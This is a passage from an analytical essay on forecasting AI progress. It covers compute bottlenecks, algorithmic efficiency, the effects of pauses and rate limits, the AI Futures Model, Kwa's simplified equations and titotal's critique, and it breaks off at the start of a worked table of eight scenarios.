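An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) also shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. These figures show that the laboratories use AI far more than they did, but spending and lines of code do not measure discoveries. A share that grows 100-fold can also remain small if it started near zero. By comparison, technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

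A real acceleration should soon show up in capability scores. In simulations under realistic conditions, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without an acceleration. In the real data, the method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, around the time that models trained to reason step by step arrived. A single new technique can thus speed up progress without self-sustaining feedback.

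### Compute as a bottleneck

The main objection to a self-sustaining acceleration is that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. In a literature review and small-scale tests described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. With a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI researchers might have plenty of good ideas but be unable to test them.

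Methods may also need scale to be useful at all. As Tadepalli summarises it, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to a factor of 2,700 from changes that help more at larger scale and a factor of 2.6 from everything else. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of methods and C is the amount of compute. Once A exceeds C, better methods add nothing until developers increase compute.

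One reply is that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given capability needs half as much compute to train, the same chips can train twice as many. This helps only if researchers can test their ideas on such models instead of at the largest scale available. Research hasn't settled whether labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues summarise an attempt to measure this from changes in relative prices as inconclusive, and the METR note describes the evidence for each proposed bottleneck as less than overwhelming. Developers are also unlikely to hold compute fixed while AI research is accelerating, since successful systems would help pay for more chips.

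If the objection is right, algorithmic progress depends on the investment scenario, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and forecasters who vary A and C independently would understate how much investment matters. If it is wrong, A could rise quickly even with flat spending.

Acceleration could also stall because AI systems improve only some parts of the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick only the apples they can reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the formula 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where 1/A₁ and 1/A₂ are the amounts of compute needed for two necessary processes and 1/A is the total. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1, and it could only double even if AI systems improved the second process without limit. The result would be a short spurt of progress, probably in work that software can check,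 such as making code run faster.

### What becomes cheaper in either case

A method remains known once someone has found it, so A rises whether progress accelerates or slows. The forecast that A will rise is therefore robust, but the size of the rise depends on the scenario. Even with λ = 0.8, a given capability needs about 16,000 times less training compute after twenty years. If research input did not grow, A would still increase 41-fold in the same example. If only improvements that work at every scale counted, the gain would be about sixfold at their historical rate of about 9 per cent a year.

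The price of using AI depends on hardware, competition and how much computation a model does for each answer, as well as on algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After looking only at open models to limit the effect of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. But over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length.

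Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text, but the price per token can be a misleading measure of what a model costs to use. The MIRI post compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and performs better. But it costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and its answers are much longer.

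More recent data on the price of completed tasks neither confirm nor contradict the fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a central estimate of a rise from April 2025, but the interval includes both a large fall and a larger rise. The data are weak because the study applies token counts from July and August 2026 to all earlier months, and its prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the lowest cost for their performance. It is therefore safer to forecast that a given capability will take less compute to reproduce by 2046 than that every task will cost less.

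How soon other developers can match today's best model depends on how fast the compute needed to train an equivalent falls. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about two years if that requirement fell threefold a year, ten months if it fell 16-fold and under seven months if it fell 60-fold. The public could then download an equivalent model only if one of these developers chose to release it.

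## Policy: pauses, limits and the effect of forecasts on choices

Governments and AI companies can deliberately slow AI progress by pausing training, limiting how much compute developers may use, or restricting who may buy chips. Some forecasters include such measures in their scenarios, but others assume that nobody will take them.

### Delays and rate limits

A halt stops progress for a fixed period, after which it continues at the old rate, so every later milestone arrives late by the length of the halt. A rate limit slows progress, and the delay grows for as long as the limit lasts. Cutting the rate to a fraction k of its old value for T years delays progress by (1 − k) × T years, so halving the rate for ten years causes a five-year delay.

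The table shows how many years from now a milestone would arrive under different policies.

| No restriction | One-year halt | Half the rate for ten years | Half the rate permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| 15 | 16 | 20 | 30 |

Capability growth here means growth on a logarithmic scale, such as the number of times the time horizon doubles in a year. If capability growth is proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues derive from their model, a law that halves compute growth also halves capability growth. If methods can improve without more compute, the same law slows capability growth less.

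A delay's effect on capability depends on how fast AI would otherwise have improved. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a one-year delay makes it 8 times shorter at any later date, and a five-year delay makes it about 33,000 times shorter. With a doubling time of seven months, the factors are 3.3 and 380. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure how many years a policy would delay progress without knowing how much it would reduce capability in 2046.

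Restrictions on chip sales mainly affect which countries have the best AI. A country with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute is about a year and a half behind if compute grows 4.5-fold a year in both countries, and almost four years behind if it grows 1.8-fold. The restrictions may hardly affect the best model in the world, because other buyers can take the chips. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean the best model anywhere or the best in a particular country.

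### Catching up after a halt

A halt to training can delay progress by less than its full length if developers keep accumulating chips. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, and growth otherwise follows Kwa's rates of 2.6-fold a year for training compute and fivefold for methods. If developers keep buying chips during the ban, they can then start a run as large as the one they would have trained anyway. If methods did not improve during the ban, effective compute would be a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, a delay of about seven and a half months. If methods improved at half their usual rate, the delay would be under four months.

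Researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. Gloor (2023) describes the reasoning in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance*. At first, training runs grow because developers spend more and each dollar buys more compute. Once the leading developer spends as much as it is willing to, growth comes mostly from better hardware. A halt before that point leaves room for spending to jump afterwards. Gloor treats this as a consideration against restricting the largest runs, but still favours acting immediately.

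However, the number of chips that accumulate during a halt depends on AI progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that better AI brings in revenue, investment, talent and useful data. A halt would reduce all of these, so developers would probably buy fewer chips. It also mentions that progress could have the opposite effect if frightening capabilities turned people against advanced AI or led to legal restrictions. A halt could postpone that reaction.

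Chips also wear out or become obsolete. GATE assumes that 30 per cent of the stock is lost each year, which would leave less than 3 per cent of today's chips after a ten-year halt. Improvements in chip design would survive the halt, and if performance per dollar kept improving 1.3-fold a year, each dollar would buy about 14 times as much compute after ten years. As a halt lengthens, stockpiled chips therefore matter less and cheaper hardware matters more.

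The effect of a pause also depends on how companies use their chips during it. The first of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a mandatory, temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for inference, which means running existing models. IFP, an American think tank, proposes incentives to move compute and staff towards inference and new applications if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. Both ideas would make a slowdown cheaper by protecting companies' income, but that income would also pay for more chips, which would let companies make up more of the lost progress later.

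Rate limits can create an overhang too. Halving the rate for ten years delays progress by five years only if developers then return to the old rate without catching up. A government could prevent a jump by lifting the limit gradually.

### What forecasters assume about policy

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI Futures Model, made its August 2026 forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's next forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. They expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel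 Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, had put the chance of this AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

An estimate of the chance that a milestone will be reached by a given date has to include the chance of a slowdown. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 per cent chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2027, the overall probability is 45 per cent.

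People who make the same assumption about policy can still disagree. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If nobody tried to slow down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. AI that beats top experts in every field might also need data from those fields, which faster AI research would not supply. Knowing future policy would not remove this uncertainty, because it exists even within the no-slowdown scenario.

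Forecasts that give dates both with and without a policy are rare. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes closest. In its Plan A scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But the group presents Plan A as a recommendation, so the ten-year delay is a goal for governments rather than an estimate of what a treaty would probably achieve. The group's earlier *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) aimed at predictive accuracy. It has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending that start from roughly the same premises. A limited search found no comparable pair of dates for export controls or a war over Taiwan.

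### The pauses and proposals of 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The endorsements followed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted to gain an extra year or two.

The pauses that followed were much shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training,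 urges AI guardrails*, 2026), a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and will make up for some of the delay.

Neither pause would noticeably change a twenty-year forecast. Even if every developer had stopped for six weeks and nobody caught up afterwards, the time horizon at any later date would be about 21 per cent shorter, given a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler estimates that the human task times could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is a much larger difference. If only one company stops, its competitors can still advance the best available model.

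The White House accord of 29 September would not register either. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these measures limits compute or the pace of training, though auditors could later help enforce a law that limited them.

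Waiting periods could matter more, because they apply to every new model. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic has an experimental rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend substantially, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of a UA.News article.

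If a new generation of models normally takes six months and a waiting period adds its full length to each cycle, a 14-day wait would remove about 1.4 years of progress over twenty years, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would remove between 5 and 6.6 years. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait. The rule would slow fast progress more than slow progress. If AI reduced the rest of the cycle to one month, a 60-day wait would triple the cycle's length. However much AI speeds up AI research, a strict 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year.

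Amodei also suggests that a law could limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. The effect would depend on which compute the law covers. Tadepalli suspects that compute for experiments contributed to the recent acceleration, and a cap on training runs alone would leave that compute unrestricted.

Amodei prefers a different rule that would bar developers from training or deploying models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman likewise propose a movable limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. A binding limit would make the capability of the best legal model easier to forecast, because it would stay near the limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about how fast developers improve their safeguards and persuade regulators to raise the limit.

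Such a limit also needs a reliable measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some readers of an AI forecast can change the policy it depends on. Suppose a milestone has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 without a pause and a 20 per cent chance with one. Suppose also that governments are more likely to order a pause the more likely the milestone seems, so that the chance of a pause equals the published probability of the milestone. If forecasters publish 80 per cent, the true chance falls to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80, or 32 per cent. Only one published probability, p, would turn out to be correct:

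p = 0.2 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p)

The solution is 50 per cent. The two conditional forecasts, 80 per cent and 20 per cent, remain correct whatever the forecasters publish.

Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies paused in time, no superhuman AI researcher would appear by the end of 2027, and nobody could tell whether one would have appeared without the pause. Kokotajlo also estimates how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, and he explained in an interview with Lawfare why he had already changed that estimate.

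Forecasts can also speed up progress. Sarma and colleagues write that models based on compute increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI, and AI Impacts lists the promise of greater capabilities as one of the things that attract money. The same prediction of rapid progress could therefore lead a government to restrict training and an investor to fund more of it.

It is hard to show that a particular forecast had either effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report of 5 November the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts five days later, and Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. But Amodei attributed the delay to the need for better security and alignment, and the order of events does not show that either publication caused it.

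### Reporting policies separately or averaging over them

When a legislator is deciding whether to cap compute, a forecast averaged over both choices includes a guess about her own decision. AI forecasters may also have no special skill at predicting elections or treaties, so averaging can combine a weak political forecast with a stronger technical one.

Most readers, however, cannot choose the policy. A pension fund or the government of a small country has to plan for whatever the US and Chinese governments decide, so it needs a forecast averaged over the possible policies, or at least a probability for each one. Leaving policy out also biases forecast dates early, since deliberate slowdowns can delay a milestone but are unlikely to bring it forward.

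Conditions also tend to disappear when people repeat a forecast. The full title of Lifland and colleagues' post puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 without mentioning their assumption about slowdowns, and so does a remark by Kokotajlo quoted in Mother Jones. The condition can be vague, too. After the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, developers are no longer going quite as fast as technically feasible, and forecasters need to say how long a slowdown must last to count as "substantial". The most useful report would give a forecast under each policy and, separately, the probability of that policy. Readers could then calculate an average and update it when the political outlook changes.

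Conditional forecasts can mislead too, if governments restrict AI only when it advances quickly. IFP's proposal works this way, because it takes effect only once automated AI research crosses a threshold. Suppose that without a limit, a milestone would arrive in 2028 if progress is fast and in 2045 if it is slow. Governments impose a limit only if progress is fast, and it delays the milestone to 2033. A forecaster would correctly predict 2033 with the limit and 2045 without it, as if the limit brought the milestone forward by twelve years. To estimate the limit's effect, the forecaster has to ask what would happen if governments imposed it regardless of how fast AI was advancing.

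### What holds across policy paths

Whether a capability exists by 2046 depends much less on policy if developers would otherwise reach it soon. A capability that is n years away without restrictions still arrives by 2046 unless policy prevents more than 20 − n years of progress. Halving the rate of progress for the whole period would prevent ten years of it, so anything due by 2036 would still arrive. In Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 despite a ten-year delay. Something due before 2031 would miss 2046 only if a very long halt or a very severe rate limit prevented more than fifteen years of progress, or if a lasting limit kept AI below that capability. Such forecasts are robust only to policy, and the date without restrictions could itself be wrong.

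A one-year halt would delay a capability due in 2040 to 2041. Halving the rate of progress for ten years would delay it to 2045, and halving the rate permanently would delay it to 2054.

A halt to training does not remove existing models, so the best AI of 2046 will be at least as capable as today's unless governments also withdraw those models. Policy will heavily influence how much more capable it is, how large the biggest training run is and which country leads.

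## Which assumptions move the dates in simulation models

Simulation models combine assumptions about investment, algorithms and policy to calculate when a milestone will arrive. The spread of their dates depends heavily on which assumptions the modeller varies.

### From inputs to dates

A Monte Carlo simulation of AI progress starts with a set of equations and a probability distribution for each uncertain input. A computer draws one value for each input, steps the equations forward until AI reaches a given milestone, and records the date. After thousands of runs, the recorded dates form a distribution. If half of the runs reach the milestone by 2032, the median date is 2032.

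An input that the modeller fixes at one value adds nothing to the spread of forecast dates, however doubtful that value is. If every run uses the same projection of compute, for example, the forecast is conditional on that projection, and its spread measures only within-scenario uncertainty.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI research through three stages, the first of which ends with the automated coder. The model converts the growth of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success from growth over time into growth per unit of effective compute, then extends that trend to the horizon an automated coder would need to estimate the effective compute required. As AI approaches that level, it automates a growing share of coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. The added coding labour speeds up experiments, but with diminishing returns. By default,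 doubling the number of coders raises their useful output only about 1.4-fold, and experiments still need compute.

The second stage adds research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A human researcher at the 99.9th percentile is assumed to have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives research input, E, in the standard equation for algorithmic efficiency. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and people are no longer needed for AI research.

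In the third stage, AI systems improve their own methods until they approach the limits of intelligence. Suppose each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste. If m exceeds β, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability faster than the last. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, m exceeds β in 38 per cent of runs. In the median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before if only taste were improving. Many of the remaining 62 per cent of runs still reach superintelligence within a few years because compute keeps growing.

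Lifland's inputs give a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He then adjusted these dates for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model leaves out. His overall forecast in December 2025 had a 10th percentile of 2027.5, a median of 2032.5 and a 90th percentile of 2085. On those figures, the chance that no automated coder exists by 2046 is between 10 and 50 per cent. He and his colleagues have since moved their dates forward.

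The late tail is about ten times as long as the early one. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to compute and staff growing more slowly the further ahead the model runs. If a forecaster is unsure by a factor of ten how much training compute a milestone needs, that uncertainty spans 2.4 years when compute grows 2.6-fold a year, but more than ten years when it grows 1.25-fold a year.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is similar at its core. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and considered how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20 per cent of them to automating all of them. He based the total requirement on comparisons with the human brain instead of time horizons. His original inputs gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything. The AI Futures Project reports that compute has grown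 and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. With updated growth rates and the same equations, it reports medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### Measuring how much each input matters

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values, so it can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing two together. In a hypothetical model, AI automates research either quickly or slowly, and new ideas are either easy or hard to find. All four combinations are equally likely. A milestone arrives in 2048 if automation is slow and ideas are hard to find, and in 2032 otherwise. If a forecaster starts with quick automation and easy ideas and changes only one input at a time, the date stays at 2032. The forecaster would conclude that neither input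 matters, although there is a one-in-four chance of a sixteen-year delay.

Sobol indices avoid this mistake by varying all the inputs together. If Y is the date and X is one of the inputs, the first-order index is

S = V[E(Y|X)] / V[Y]

This is the share of the variance that learning X would remove on average. The total-effect index is

T = E[V(Y|all inputs except X)] / V[Y]

This is the share that would remain on average if the forecaster knew everything except X. It includes the effects that X has only in combination with other inputs.

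In the example, the variance of the date is 48. The mean date is 2040 if automation is slow and 2032 if it is quick, so the variance between those means is 16 and the first-order index for automation speed is one third. Its total-effect index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, once the forecaster knows how hard ideas are to find. If they are easy to find, no variance remains. If they are hard to find, the date is 2032 or 2048 with equal probability, and the variance is 64. The average is 32, so the total-effect index is two thirds. The other input has the same indices. The two first-order indices add up to two thirds, and the interaction between the inputs accounts for the remaining third of the variance.

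The between-scenario share from the law of total variance is the scenario's first-order index, so a small share doesn't prove that the scenario is unimportant. A compute cap could bring a date forward under some technical assumptions and push it back under others, leaving the average unchanged and the first-order index at zero.

Interactions between inputs can be large. In Tadepalli's simulation of AI research, they account for the 31 per cent of the variance that none of the six inputs explains alone.

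The formulas assume the inputs are independent. In the AI Futures Model they are not, because its developers expect AI that improves quickly at coding to improve quickly at research taste too. An index for one of these inputs would include some of the other's effect.

### The ease of successive doublings

The AI Futures Project has published a basic sensitivity analysis of its model. According to Kwa's summary, the date when the automated coder arrives depends mostly on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, the current doubling time, and the time horizon an automated coder needs. The time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute.

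The first of these inputs is the one that, by Kwa's account, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Call it d. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as much growth in effective compute as the one before. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes time D, then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Suppose the automated coder is 15 doublings away and the first doubling takes five months. With d = 1, every doubling takes five months and the milestone is 6.3 years away. It is 3.7 years away with d = 0.92, Lifland's central estimate, and 11.3 years away with d = 1.08. The effect of d compounds, so it grows with the number of doublings required.

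That number is disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether an automated coder needs a horizon of only one month or one of 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take three to six years at the doubling times METR has measured. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon is over a century. With Kokotajlo's own settings for the other inputs, replacing an accelerating trend with a plain exponential delays the automated coder by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. If the exponential also has a four-month doubling time, the date is 2030. The 21-year range therefore depends on the other settings as well as on d.

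Kwa argues that the late end of the range is already implausible. Suppose AI had automated at most 20 per cent of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5 per cent a year later. If automation kept following the S-shaped curve through those two points, it would reach 95 per cent at a time horizon of about 14 years, far short of Lifland's century. This would rule out most of the latest dates. But both percentages are guesses about how much AI helped, and the developers of the AI Futures Model replied that there is too little evidence to establish even the shape of the curve.

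### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. That model, the predecessor of the AI Futures Model, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

The forecasters gave a weight of 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The forecasters attached no uncertainty to the 10 per cent, although it was among the most influential numbers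 in the model.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. Data this sparse can't support a model with many parameters, titotal argued, and people should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty to plans that rely on such a forecast.

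The model also had a problem when run backwards. It implied that AI research was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding it up by only 3 to 30 per cent.

The AI 2027 team paid titotal $500 and traced this last problem to a bug. The bug by itself had made the median date nine months too early. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

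The team defended the accelerating curve by arguing that AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such AI is possible with finite compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also said that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because they tie the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is. In the nanosecond example, going back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings, so on the same curve the first doubling would take 16 years and the infinite horizon would be 163 years away.

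But the argument for an eventual infinity doesn't show when the acceleration begins, or that 10 per cent is the right figure. The team agreed that many curves fit the data. They argue for modelling anyway because people must make decisions, such as whether to start law school, and intuition with a model is a better guide than intuition alone. That is reasonable if one varies the shape of the curve and looks at the whole range of dates, but it gives little support to any single year.

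The team's later work also shows how much the equations matter. With median inputs, the AI 2027 model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. The developers attribute about two years of this five-year difference to a smaller boost from early AI assistance in the newer model. The boost is smaller partly because the older model ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the addition of compute for experiments, and new estimates for other inputs each account for about one year. The developers say these improvements changed their views more than new data did.

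### Kwa's eight parameters

In his note for METR, Kwa simplifies the AI Futures Model to two equations. With A for algorithmic efficiency, they are

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(A × C) − ln H))

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does 99 per cent of all tasks, each of the rest gets 100 times as much human labour. σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 without reaching it. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

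| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of A in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of that sum, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The range for 1/v means that raising automation from 50 to 73 per cent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around.

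The note gives the median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research as late 2032 in one passage and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most runs. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the results implied an implausibly high probability of 99 per cent automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he is more uncertain overall than the model's results would suggest.

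Kwa plotted the median date against each input while the others varied over their ranges. High values of β and 1/v delay the milestone most. Labour's share of research input makes little difference, because labour and compute both grow quickly. This method is better than holding the other inputs at their central values, but like a first-order index it averages over interactions.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis also covers only the five inputs that have ranges. The growth of A in January 2026 and the paths of labour and compute are the same in every run. His spread of dates therefore includes no uncertainty about investment or policy, and the analysis can't show whether either affects the dates.

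### The exception for walls and slowdowns

Kwa suspects that every reasonable model will put the first superhuman AI researchers before 2036 "unless AI progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed". He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and developers run out of useful new ways to spend resources. His forecast therefore covers only scenarios in which investment, algorithms and policy all stay favourable to AI progress.

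The equations can be used to test how much the exception leaves out. With every input at the midpoint of its range, they give 99 per cent automation in early 2033, close to Kwa's median. The next table gives a rough calculation, separate from Kwa's results, of what happens if one or two assumptions change in January 2030 and the rest stay the same.

| Change in 2030 | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
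| Compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, as with flat spending | Late 2035 |
| Methods stop improving | 2038 |
| Compute stops growing, as under a strict cap | About 2053 |
| Compute and methods both stop | Never |

With flat spending, the date falls just within Kwa's limit. A freeze on compute delays it by twenty years because the exponents make research output depend more on compute than on labour. At their midpoints, ten times as much compute raises output nearly fivefold, while a hundred times as much labour raises it only 2.6-fold, so AI systems that do almost all the research can't make up for the missing compute. The delay would probably be shorter in a model where better research taste makes each experiment more valuable.

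The compute path also changes how much β matters. On Kwa's path, raising β from 0.65 to 0.9 delays 99 per cent automation by about two years. If compute stops growing in 2030, the same change delays it by about eighty years.

The automated share of research tasks in 2046 is much closer to being robust than the date of 99 per cent automation, even though both come from the same runs. In the calculation, AI can already do 94 per cent of research tasks when the freeze begins. By 2046 it can do about 98.7 per cent with the freeze and over 99.9 per cent without it. But the share left to humans is more than ten times as large with the freeze, so a forecast of that quantity would depend strongly on policy.

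Even within the favourable family, Kwa's own analysis weakens his claim that a date after 2036 would need both a high β and slow automation. It shows that a 1/v above 3.6 is enough to push the median into 2036. His range for 1/v runs to 4.2, and if the distribution peaks in the middle of that range, about one draw in ten is above 3.6. The AI Futures Model can also give 2049 for the automated coder without any wall, because doublings of the time horizon don't get easier.

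### Agreement between related models

These models have similar central dates. Lifland's overall median for the automated coder is mid-2032, Kwa's for 99 per cent automation is late 2032, and Davidson's updated model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. With its median inputs, GATE gives 2034 for artificial general intelligence. Kwa concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification.

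Kwa removed the time horizon, research taste and full automation of coding, and the median hardly moved, so the early-2030s date doesn't depend on the details of how the AI Futures Model treats them. But he kept the equation for algorithmic efficiency, and his compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. He also learned how that model works by talking to its developers, and in his note he doesn't describe any component of his own model as new.

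The other models are also related. Davidson's takeoff model inspired many of the choices in the AI Futures Model, and GATE sets its compute requirement with the same brain-based method as Davidson's model. His later model with Houlden for Forethought starts after AI has automated AI research. It assumes that software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. That range comes partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from a formula that combines labour and compute in the same way as Kwa's.

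Shared assumptions reduce what agreement can prove. If n models have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of those errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of further models with the same correlation would be worth more than 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI models, but a shared compute path alone would make it high. If investment collapsed in 2030, all of the models that assume continued growth would be wrong in the same direction.

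A method from outside this family of models would be more informative. The AI Futures Project mentions one that extrapolates revenue and uses no research equation. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion in 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. This date agrees with the simulations, but the extrapolation also assumes that the present boom continues.

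## Methods for finding quantities that hold across scenarios

When models assume the same compute path, their agreement on a date doesn't show that the date would hold under a different path. To find out which forecasts would hold, a forecaster has to change the assumptions and recalculate. There are at least five ways to do this, and an invented example small enough to check by hand shows how each works and where it fails.

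### An example with eight scenarios

Suppose that three things are uncertain and that each can go one of two ways.

- **Investment.** Training compute grows fivefold a year during a boom that lasts either five years or two. After the boom it grows 1.3-fold a year, roughly what better chips would provide on a flat budget.
- **Algorithms.** Measured in powers of ten, algorithmic efficiency grows either as fast as training compute ("fast methods") or half as fast ("slow methods").
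- **Policy.** Progress either continues without interruption or stops completely for three years, starting at the end of year two. After a halt, growth resumes where it left off and nobody catches up.

A near milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute (three powers of ten), and a far milestone requires 100,000 times (five powers of ten).

Fivefold growth adds 0.70 powers of ten a year, and 1.3-fold growth adds 0.114. With a two-year boom and slow methods, effective compute gains 1.5 × 0.70 = 1.05 powers of ten a year during the boom and 1.5 × 0.114 = 0.171 a year afterwards. When the boom ends, the far milestone is still 2.90 powers of ten away, so reaching it takes another 17 years. The table gives the arrival times in years from now.

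| Boom | Methods | Near milestone | Far milestone | Near, with halt | Far, with halt |
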